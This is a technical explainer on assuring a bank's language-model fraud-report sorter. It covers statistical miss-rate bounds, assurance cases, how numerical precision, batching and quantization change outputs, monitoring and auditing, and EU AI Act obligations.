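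Reweighting the old test sample cannot account for a kind of message it never included, such as when an app update adds "Sent from my phone" to every message. The bank can still state a useful worst case if the change affects only some messages. If the new kind makes up a share ε of all messages, the failure rate can rise by at most ε, so a change to 2% of messages raises a bound of 1% to about 3%. If every message changes, the bound rises to 100% and is useless.

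A deployer can bound the failure rate separately for typed, spoken and scanned messages, which protects against changes in the mix without any reweighting. If each rate is below 1%, the overall rate is too, whatever the mix. Salem and colleagues' method sets a separate threshold for each group and divides δ among the groups. It never exceeded the limit in 500 trials with Llama 3.1 8B, but the model answered only 47.5% of the questions instead of 69.5%.

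*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Its method keeps adjusting when to abstain, using feedback on whether the model's answers were right. This controls the error rate among answered inputs over a long period, but the rate can exceed the target in the meantime. At the bank, feedback on a missed fraud report may arrive weeks late, when the customer complains, or never.

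### Rare failures

Some failures are so serious that even a 1% failure rate is far too high. By the rule of three, a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 messages without a failure, and a bound of 1 in a million requires 3 million. The model could process 3 million messages in 38 hours at 46 milliseconds each. But if a person needs 30 seconds to label each one, labeling them all would take 25,000 hours.

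The bank can test fewer messages if it makes stronger assumptions. Suppose it believes that a certain severe failure can happen only with scanned letters, which make up 5% of its messages. A test of 1,500 letters without a failure bounds the failure rate for letters at 0.2%, and therefore the rate across all messages at 1 in 10,000. This test is 20 times smaller, but it doesn't support the overall bound if the failure can also happen with typed messages, which the bank didn't test.

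The bank could also extrapolate from the margins. If 1,000 margins average 5 with a standard deviation of 1 and follow a normal distribution, about 3 messages in 10 million have a negative margin and fail. A distribution with slightly heavier tails (Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom) would look almost the same in a sample of 1,000, but it gives about 7 failures in a million, roughly 25 times as many. The estimate depends almost entirely on the shape of the tail, where the bank has no data. A certificate for one message avoids this problem, but it covers only that message and the stated changes.

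### A full calculation for the bank

The bank wants to limit the share of fraud reports that end up in the ordinary queue without anyone reading them. After choosing its template and freezing the system, it takes a random sample of 1,000 recent fraud reports, no more than one per customer, exactly as the system received them. These contain typos and recognition errors at their natural rates, so the bank doesn't need to add any artificially. To find the reports, people have to check messages from both queues, because the fraud team's files leave out the reports that the system missed.

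Its target is a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. It lists five thresholds in advance and tests them from the strictest to the loosest. A separate sample of 1,000 other messages shows how much extra reading each threshold causes. Suppose the results are:

| "No" must lead by more than | Fraud reports missed | Chance of so few misses at a true rate of 1% | Other messages sent to a reader |
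|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.004% | 31% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.3% | 19% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9% | 11% |
| 1 | 7 | 22% | 5% |
| 0 | 20 | Over 99% | 0% |

The first three thresholds pass, because their probabilities are below 5%. The fourth does not, so the bank stops there and uses a threshold of 2. Fixed-sequence testing requires no further correction. Conformal risk control would have allowed the threshold of 1, which had seven misses, but the bank could then have made only a weaker promise.

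Suppose the bank gets 10,000 messages a week, of which 500 report fraud. Each week, people would read about 1,050 messages that the system would otherwise file, which takes about 17.5 hours at a minute each. They would catch about 8 of the 10 fraud reports that the system now misses each week. Whether it is worth spending about two hours of reading on each report caught depends on how much harm a delay would do.

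The bank can now promise, with 95% confidence, that the frozen system files at most 1% of fraud reports unread, as long as the reports resemble those in the sample. That is an average of at most five a week, but if the true rate were 1%, ten or more reports would go unread in roughly one week in 30.

The promise covers only fraud reports, so it doesn't depend on how common they are. If reports rose to 80% of messages after a data breach, the limit would still be 1% of reports, although that would mean up to 80 a week. A promise about the share of fraud reports in the ordinary queue would fail, because that share could rise from at most 0.06% to as much as 4.3%. Even the promise about reports would fail if customers described the breach in words that rarely appeared in the sample.

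The promise also doesn't hold for each channel separately. If only 30 of the 1,000 reports were scanned letters, the upper bound on their miss rate is 9.5%, even if none were missed. To promise 1% for letters, the bank would have to test about 300 of them without a miss. Until it has that many, it could have people read every letter. Letters would be 3% of all messages, so this would take about five hours a week.

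## What should an assurance case contain, and what keeps it valid?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use under stated conditions. The bank's promise that it files at most 1% of fraud reports unread depends on a test of 1,000 reports. It also depends on people having labelled those reports correctly, on the system in use being the one that passed, and on customers continuing to write the same way. The assurance case lists these conditions beside the test result so that somebody outside the project can check them.

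### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers have long written such cases for railways, nuclear plants and aircraft, usually under the name of safety cases. A case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. "The system is robust" is too vague, whereas "the system files at most 1% of fraud reports unread" is specific enough to test. An argument then divides the claim into smaller ones, each of which needs evidence and usually some assumptions:

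| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The tested system met the limit | Four misses in 1,000 reports | The reports are independent of each other |
| The labels were right | Two people labelled each message without seeing the model's answer | They don't share a blind spot |
| Future reports resemble the sample | A random draw from recent reports | Customers' wording stays about the same |
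| The system in use is the tested one | Records of every file and setting | Nobody bypasses the release process |

Many engineers diagram the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate shapes for claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions, so that a reader can see which claims depend on a doubtful assumption.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), adapts this approach to machine learning. AMLAS combines reusable argument patterns with a six-stage process: setting the scope, writing the requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and reports that the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

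A bank that sorts messages doesn't need that much paperwork, and AMLAS is an imperfect fit for it. The training stage suits developers who train their own model, but the bank downloaded a finished one and probably knows little about its training data, so it has to rely more on verification.

AMLAS also covers only the machine learning component. York's later guidance, SACE, covers the whole system in its surroundings and has eight stages, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. For the bank, the whole system includes the staff who read uncertain messages, because correctly passing a message to a person is useless if nobody opens it for a week.

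### The bank's case in brief

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 95% confidence, the system files at most 1% of fraud reports in the ordinary queue unread |
| Permitted inputs | Typed messages and transcribed calls in English, no longer than the longest in the sample. Everything else goes to a person, including scanned letters |
| Tolerated perturbations | Typos, rewording, non-native English and speech recognition errors, in the amounts that occurred in the sample. Deliberate attempts to mislead the model are outside the claim |
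| Failure bound | Four misses in 1,000 reports, with the threshold set at 2 |
| Abstentions | A person reads every message where "no" leads by 2 or less, and every unreadable reply, within one working day |
| Remaining risks | Up to five reports a week, on average, may wait for days. New kinds of fraud may do worse, and the sample is too small to bound the rate for small groups of customers |
| Acceptance | The head of fraud operations signs for these risks and for about 22 hours of reading a week. The signature expires after a year |

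Excluding the scanned letters weakens the evidence slightly. If 30 of the 1,000 reports were letters and all four misses were typed or spoken, the bank has four misses in 970 reports. If the true miss rate were 1%, the bank would see four or fewer misses about 3.5% of the time, which is still below the permitted 5%.

The claim doesn't cover mistakes by the readers. In the test, 16 of the 1,000 reports went to a reader because "no" led by 2 or less, which corresponds to about eight a week. If the readers overlooked one in ten of these, the bank would mishandle nearly one more report a week. The bank can measure how often readers overlook fraud by slipping known fraud reports into their work.

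Someone accountable for the harm when a report is lost or misrouted should be the one to accept the risks. The team that built the system is a poor choice because it benefits from the launch and doesn't deal with the customers.

### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

People who write an assurance case are trying to show that a system is acceptable, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety cases invite this confirmation bias and that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

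In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, in part because the people who compiled it assumed the aircraft was safe.

The usual reply is to make independent challenge part of the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes templates for "argument defeaters", which are reasons why an argument might fail. The paper describes two workshops held to find such reasons, attended by staff from Britain's defence ministry and its science laboratory and by experts from the United States and Germany. The workshops show that the practice is feasible, but not that it prevents accidents.

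A challenger at the bank might suggest that the people who collected the sample overlooked fraud reports with unusual wording. This would matter because the model probably misses the same ones. Suppose they overlooked ten such reports and the model misses six of them. The bank would then have ten misses in 1,010 reports, with an upper bound of about 1.7% on its miss rate, so it couldn't promise 1%. To check, a second team could relabel some of the messages the first team marked as ordinary.

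The challenger needs the power to choose test messages, see the results of failed tests and delay the launch. It would also help if the challenger came from outside the bank, because colleagues often share the same assumptions.

### What must stay frozen

The evidence applies only to the configuration that the bank tested. Freezing the weights is the obvious step, but other parts of the system can change an answer just as easily:

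| Part | What to record | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of every file | Alter any answer |
| Tokenizer | A hash of its vocabulary and settings | Cut the same word into different pieces |
| Template | The exact text, with spaces and line breaks | Shift the logits for every message |
| Numerical precision | The number format and any compression | Round the logits differently |
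| Serving software and hardware | Versions, settings, batch size and type of processor | Add the same numbers in a different order |
| Surrounding programs | Versions of the speech recognizer, text cleaning and answer reader, and the threshold | Change what the model receives or what happens to its answer |

A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so the bank's software can check the hashes each time it starts and refuse to run if one has changed.

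Numerical precision is easy to overlook because it can change even when the model's files stay the same. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that serving software converts a downloaded model to a number format that may depend on a default setting. Two machines with identical files can therefore run the model in different formats.

The two most common formats, BF16 and FP16, both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 stores fewer significant digits. Between 8 and 16, BF16 values are 0.0625 apart, compared with about 0.008 for FP16. If the exact logits were 14.20 for "yes" and 14.17 for "no", FP16 would keep "yes" ahead, but BF16 would store both as 14.1875, and the answer would depend on how the software breaks ties.

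Du and colleagues ran models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in both formats with greedy decoding. Depending on the model and the test, 49% to 100% of the outputs differed. In one test with a small Llama model, 59 of 100 outputs differed, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied at the point where the outputs diverged. In matched cases where the outputs agreed, the median margin between the top two tokens was 5.9.

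These rates don't apply to one-word answers, because in a long text a single changed token can alter everything after it. Even in long outputs, a change in the text often doesn't affect whether the answer is right. On a coding test, Qwen2.5 3B wrote the same program in both formats only 26% of the time, but the two programs either both passed or both failed the tests 98% of the time. On school mathematics problems, however, changing the format switched 19% of the model's final answers between right and wrong.

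Companies that can't avoid mixing formats can partly fix the problem by recalculating the final layer in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, whenever the top two logits are within 0.001 of each other. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time. It stopped helping when the software processed eight or more prompts together. The bank can instead choose one format and keep it.

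### How batching changes a greedy answer

Serving software often processes several messages together in a batch to make better use of the graphics processor. In exact arithmetic, the other messages in the batch couldn't affect the result, but with rounding, the result depends on the order of additions, which the batch can change. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

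Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains how this affects language models. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. The same batch of requests always gives the same results, but a customer's message is processed with a different number of others each time. The message's logits can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

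Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens" and eight as "New York City". With kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds with these kernels instead of 26.

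For a one-word answer, only the first token counts, so the bank needs to know how far batching can move a logit. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared single prompts with batches of 32 at 32,640 token choices by a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters:

| Number format | Changed tokens | Change in the gap that 99.9% of cases stayed within |
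|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 320 (0.98%) | 0.375 |
| FP16 | 45 (0.14%) | 0.047 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.00006 |

In a separate FP16 run, every token that changed had a gap of less than 0.05 between its top two logits, so batching changed only near-ties. *MarginGate* (2026) found the same pattern in larger models. It made the output of Llama 3.1 8B independent of the batch by rechecking the 18.6% of tokens with the smallest gaps. Far fewer tokens than that change, but the method has to recheck every token that might.

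Batching matters differently for the bank. The bank files a message only if "no" leads by more than 2, so batching is most likely to affect messages where the lead is about 2. In the bank's test, four reports were above this threshold and were therefore missed. If batching had moved one more across it, there would have been five misses. At a true miss rate of 1%, the chance of five or fewer is 6.6%, which is too high for the threshold to pass. The bank should therefore run its test exactly as it will run the system.

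Checking a single batch size isn't enough. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt to Qwen3 8B gave the same output alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but a different one in a batch of 8. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the effect can also vanish at particular input lengths. With 512 tokens, batching changed nothing at any size they tested. With 384 tokens, it changed nothing in a batch of 32 but shifted more than half of the gaps in batches of 8 and 16.

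*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy outputs in BF16 also changed with the number and type of graphics processors, and recommends FP32 for single greedy runs. For the bank's model, FP32 would roughly double memory use, from 15 to 30 gigabytes.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to solve the problem by training models to widen the gap between their top two logits. This reduced the number of changed tokens by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points, and tokens could still flip at the same gaps as before.

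A much simpler solution is for the bank to process every message alone. At 46 milliseconds each, 10,000 messages a week take less than eight minutes. The bank should also turn off features that reuse or split up parts of a prompt, since these too can change the order of additions.

### What quantization changes

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. It rounds far more coarsely than a change from FP16 to BF16, yet average accuracy often barely moves. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gives these results for Llama 3.1 8B:

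| Version | Memory (GB) | Accuracy (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 14.8 | 77.3 | |
| 8-bit | 8.3 | 77.1 | 1.1 |
| 6-bit, mixed | 6.6 | 77.7 | 1.6 |
| 4-bit, mixed | 5.2 | 77.1 | 2.7 |
| 4-bit, uniform | 4.9 | 77.2 | 4.1 |
| 2-bit, mixed | 3.6 | 74.6 | 10.7 |

As precision is reduced to 4 bits, accuracy stays within half a percentage point of the original model's, but the share of flipped answers rises steadily. If every flip was a change between right and wrong, about 1.5% of the mixed 4-bit version's answers went from right to wrong and 1.3% from wrong to right. The uniform 4-bit version has almost the same size and accuracy but about 50% more flips, so the bank could not have told from accuracy alone which version stays closer to the model it tested.

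The number of bits is also a poor guide by itself. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), an 8-bit method that compressed only the weights of Llama 2 7B flipped 0.6% of the model's answers on MMLU. Another method, which also stored the model's intermediate values in 8 bits, flipped 13.6%.

Quantization doesn't seem to make typos more harmful. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B and five 4-bit versions on prompts with typos, emojis and slang, and found that quantization did not worsen performance on them. The evidence comes from only one base model, but a simple calculation makes the result plausible. Suppose typos shift margins with a standard deviation of 0.8, and quantization adds an independent shift with a standard deviation of 0.3. The combined standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.3²) = 0.85, so for a message with a margin of 1.3, the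 chance of a flip rises only from 5.2% to 6.4%.

The bank's failure bound still doesn't apply to a quantized copy. If 2.7% of fraud reports got a different answer and every change turned a correct answer into a miss, the miss rate could rise from 1% to 3.7%. That is very unlikely, but the bank can only rule it out by testing the copy.

### Monitoring without labels

Freezing keeps the system constant, but customers still change. The bank doesn't know the correct labels of incoming messages, so each week it can only compare quantities that need no labels with their usual values. Useful ones include:

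- the share of messages from each channel
- the average number of tokens per word, which rises with misspellings
- the share of messages that the model marks "yes"
- the share of messages that go to a reader
- the share of unreadable replies

In a normal week of 10,000 messages, about 1,050 go to a reader because "no" leads by too little. If the messages were independent, this number would by chance fall outside the range of roughly 960 to 1,140 in only about one week in 370. Real weeks vary more because of paydays and holidays, so the bank should set its limits from several months of records.

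These checks can detect a change in the messages but may miss a rise in errors. Suppose a new kind of fraud appears and the model confidently answers "no" to 20 reports of it each week. The share marked "yes" might fall by 0.2 percentage points, which is no more than its usual random variation between weeks. None of the 20 reports would go to a reader, so nothing would look unusual.

### Auditing messages that nobody read

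To find confident errors, auditors have to read some of the messages that the system filed. About 8,450 messages a week go into the ordinary queue unread, and if the miss rate is exactly 1%, five of them report fraud. A random sample of 250, which takes about four hours to read, has only a 14% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3,800.

Random audits are therefore too weak to confirm a miss rate of 1%, but they can detect a large increase. If the miss rate rose to 20%, the queue would gain about 100 fraud reports a week, and a random sample of 250 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

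The auditors can find more misses by reading more of the suspicious messages, such as those that mention an unknown payment, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose they read all 300 suspicious messages and find two misses, then read 2% of the others and find one more. That last miss represents about 50, so the estimated total is 52. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies so heavily on one message, but ignoring the weights would give a total of three, which is far too low.

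Later events also provide labels. When the fraud team confirms a case, it can look up the customer's first message and check where the system sent it. This takes little work and covers most real cases, but the labels arrive weeks late and leave out customers who gave up.

Over four weeks, the bank could trace about 2,000 reports this way. If the true miss rate were 1%, it would find 30 or more misses only about 2% of the time, so 30 is a reasonable alarm level. If the rate had risen to 2%, the alarm would go off about 95% of the time.

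### When to test again

The bank should decide in advance what will make it test again, because a team under pressure can always find a reason to wait.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A hash, version or setting changes | Run the saved 1,000 reports again before release |
| The app or the speech recognizer changes | Collect and label new reports from that channel |
| A monitored share leaves its usual range | Read 200 recent messages to find the cause, and collect a new sample if the wording has changed |
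| The fraud team finds 30 misses among 2,000 confirmed reports | Raise the threshold to 3 immediately, then collect a new sample |
| A year passes | Collect a new sample even if nothing seems wrong |

Running the saved reports again takes 46 seconds and requires no new labelling, so freezing the system need not delay an urgent security update. But the saved reports become less useful as a test if the bank uses them too often. If the bank tries 20 quantized versions and keeps one that passes, it has the same problem as when it picks the best of 20 templates, and it needs either the same correction or new reports.

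Raising the threshold to 3 is a useful emergency measure because it needs no new model. In the bank's test it cut the misses from four to two, but readers would have to check about 1,800 ordinary messages a week instead of 1,050. The higher threshold might not help against a new kind of fraud that the model misses with high confidence.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which the EU's legal database lists as in force, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, and backup plans are one permitted way to achieve this. Its instructions for use must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no maximum error rate, so a provider has to justify its own, and an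 assurance case is a natural way to do so.

The Act divides duties between two roles. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from a law firm, equates providers with developers and deployers with users. For high-risk systems, the main duties are:

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Manage risks and meet Article 15 | Follow the instructions for use |
| Write the technical documentation and instructions | Assign competent people to oversee the system |
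| Assess conformity before the system goes into use | Make sure that input data under its control suit the purpose |
| Monitor the system after release | Monitor its operation, keep logs and report serious problems |

A bank that builds a system on an open-weight model and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. The company that released the model has separate duties for the model, but it doesn't have to show that the model can sort the bank's messages. If the bank bought a finished system instead, the vendor would have to meet Article 15, and the bank would still have to use the system within the vendor's stated conditions.

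The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in products that other EU safety laws cover. The stated reasons are delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

A system already in use before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This rule may give companies a reason to keep an old model when a newer one would be more robust. It also makes version records legally useful. Replacing the model could well count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether switching to a quantized copy would.

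The regulation also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### Which uses are high-risk?

Annex III includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as National Law Review summarizes it. Sorting a bank's messages is not listed, and the entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. But the annex does list systems that classify emergency calls, so an ambulance service using nearly identical software would probably have to meet Article 15.

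Some systems in a listed area are exempt because they perform only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release, and the authorities can ask to see it.

The amended Act already requires the bank, like every provider and deployer, to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though it doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. The bank could do this by teaching the readers why the system passes some messages to them.

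### Voluntary standards

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, from two international standards bodies, deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks:

- Part 1, which IEC (2021) lists as a technical report, gives background on existing methods.
- Part 2, which ISO (2023) published as a full standard, covers formal methods. These can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.
- Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO lists it as a final draft at the approval stage, one step beyond the draft that its members voted on earlier.

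Part 3 is probably the most relevant to the bank, whose main evidence is a statistical bound. The formal methods in Part 2 have mostly worked on networks far smaller than a language model.

These documents are voluntary unless a contract or another law requires them. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. This presumption applies only after the EU publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, so complying with an ISO/IEC document does not by itself create it.

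The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. Both are voluntary. The framework treats robustness as part of being valid and reliable, and recommends that organizations document how far their results apply beyond the conditions in which a system was developed. The bank's lists of permitted inputs and remaining risks would serve that purpose.

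| Document | Binding? | Does it apply to the bank's sorter? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably not, because the use isn't high-risk |
| AI Act, duty on staff knowledge | Yes, now | Yes, if the Act covers the bank |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | No | Only if the bank chooses it or a contract requires it |
| NIST framework | No | Only if the bank chooses it or a contract requires it |

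The Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, systems built only for scientific research, and private individuals who use AI for non-professional purposes. It also doesn't apply to a British bank that uses the system's answers only in Britain. None of these users has to follow the ISO/IEC or NIST documents either.

Payment rules in Britain and the EU also generally require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after the customer reports it. A fraud report left unread for several days could put the bank in breach, even if its overall miss rate is below 1%. The person who signs the assurance case needs to know that meeting a statistical bound doesn't excuse the bank from its duty to an individual customer.
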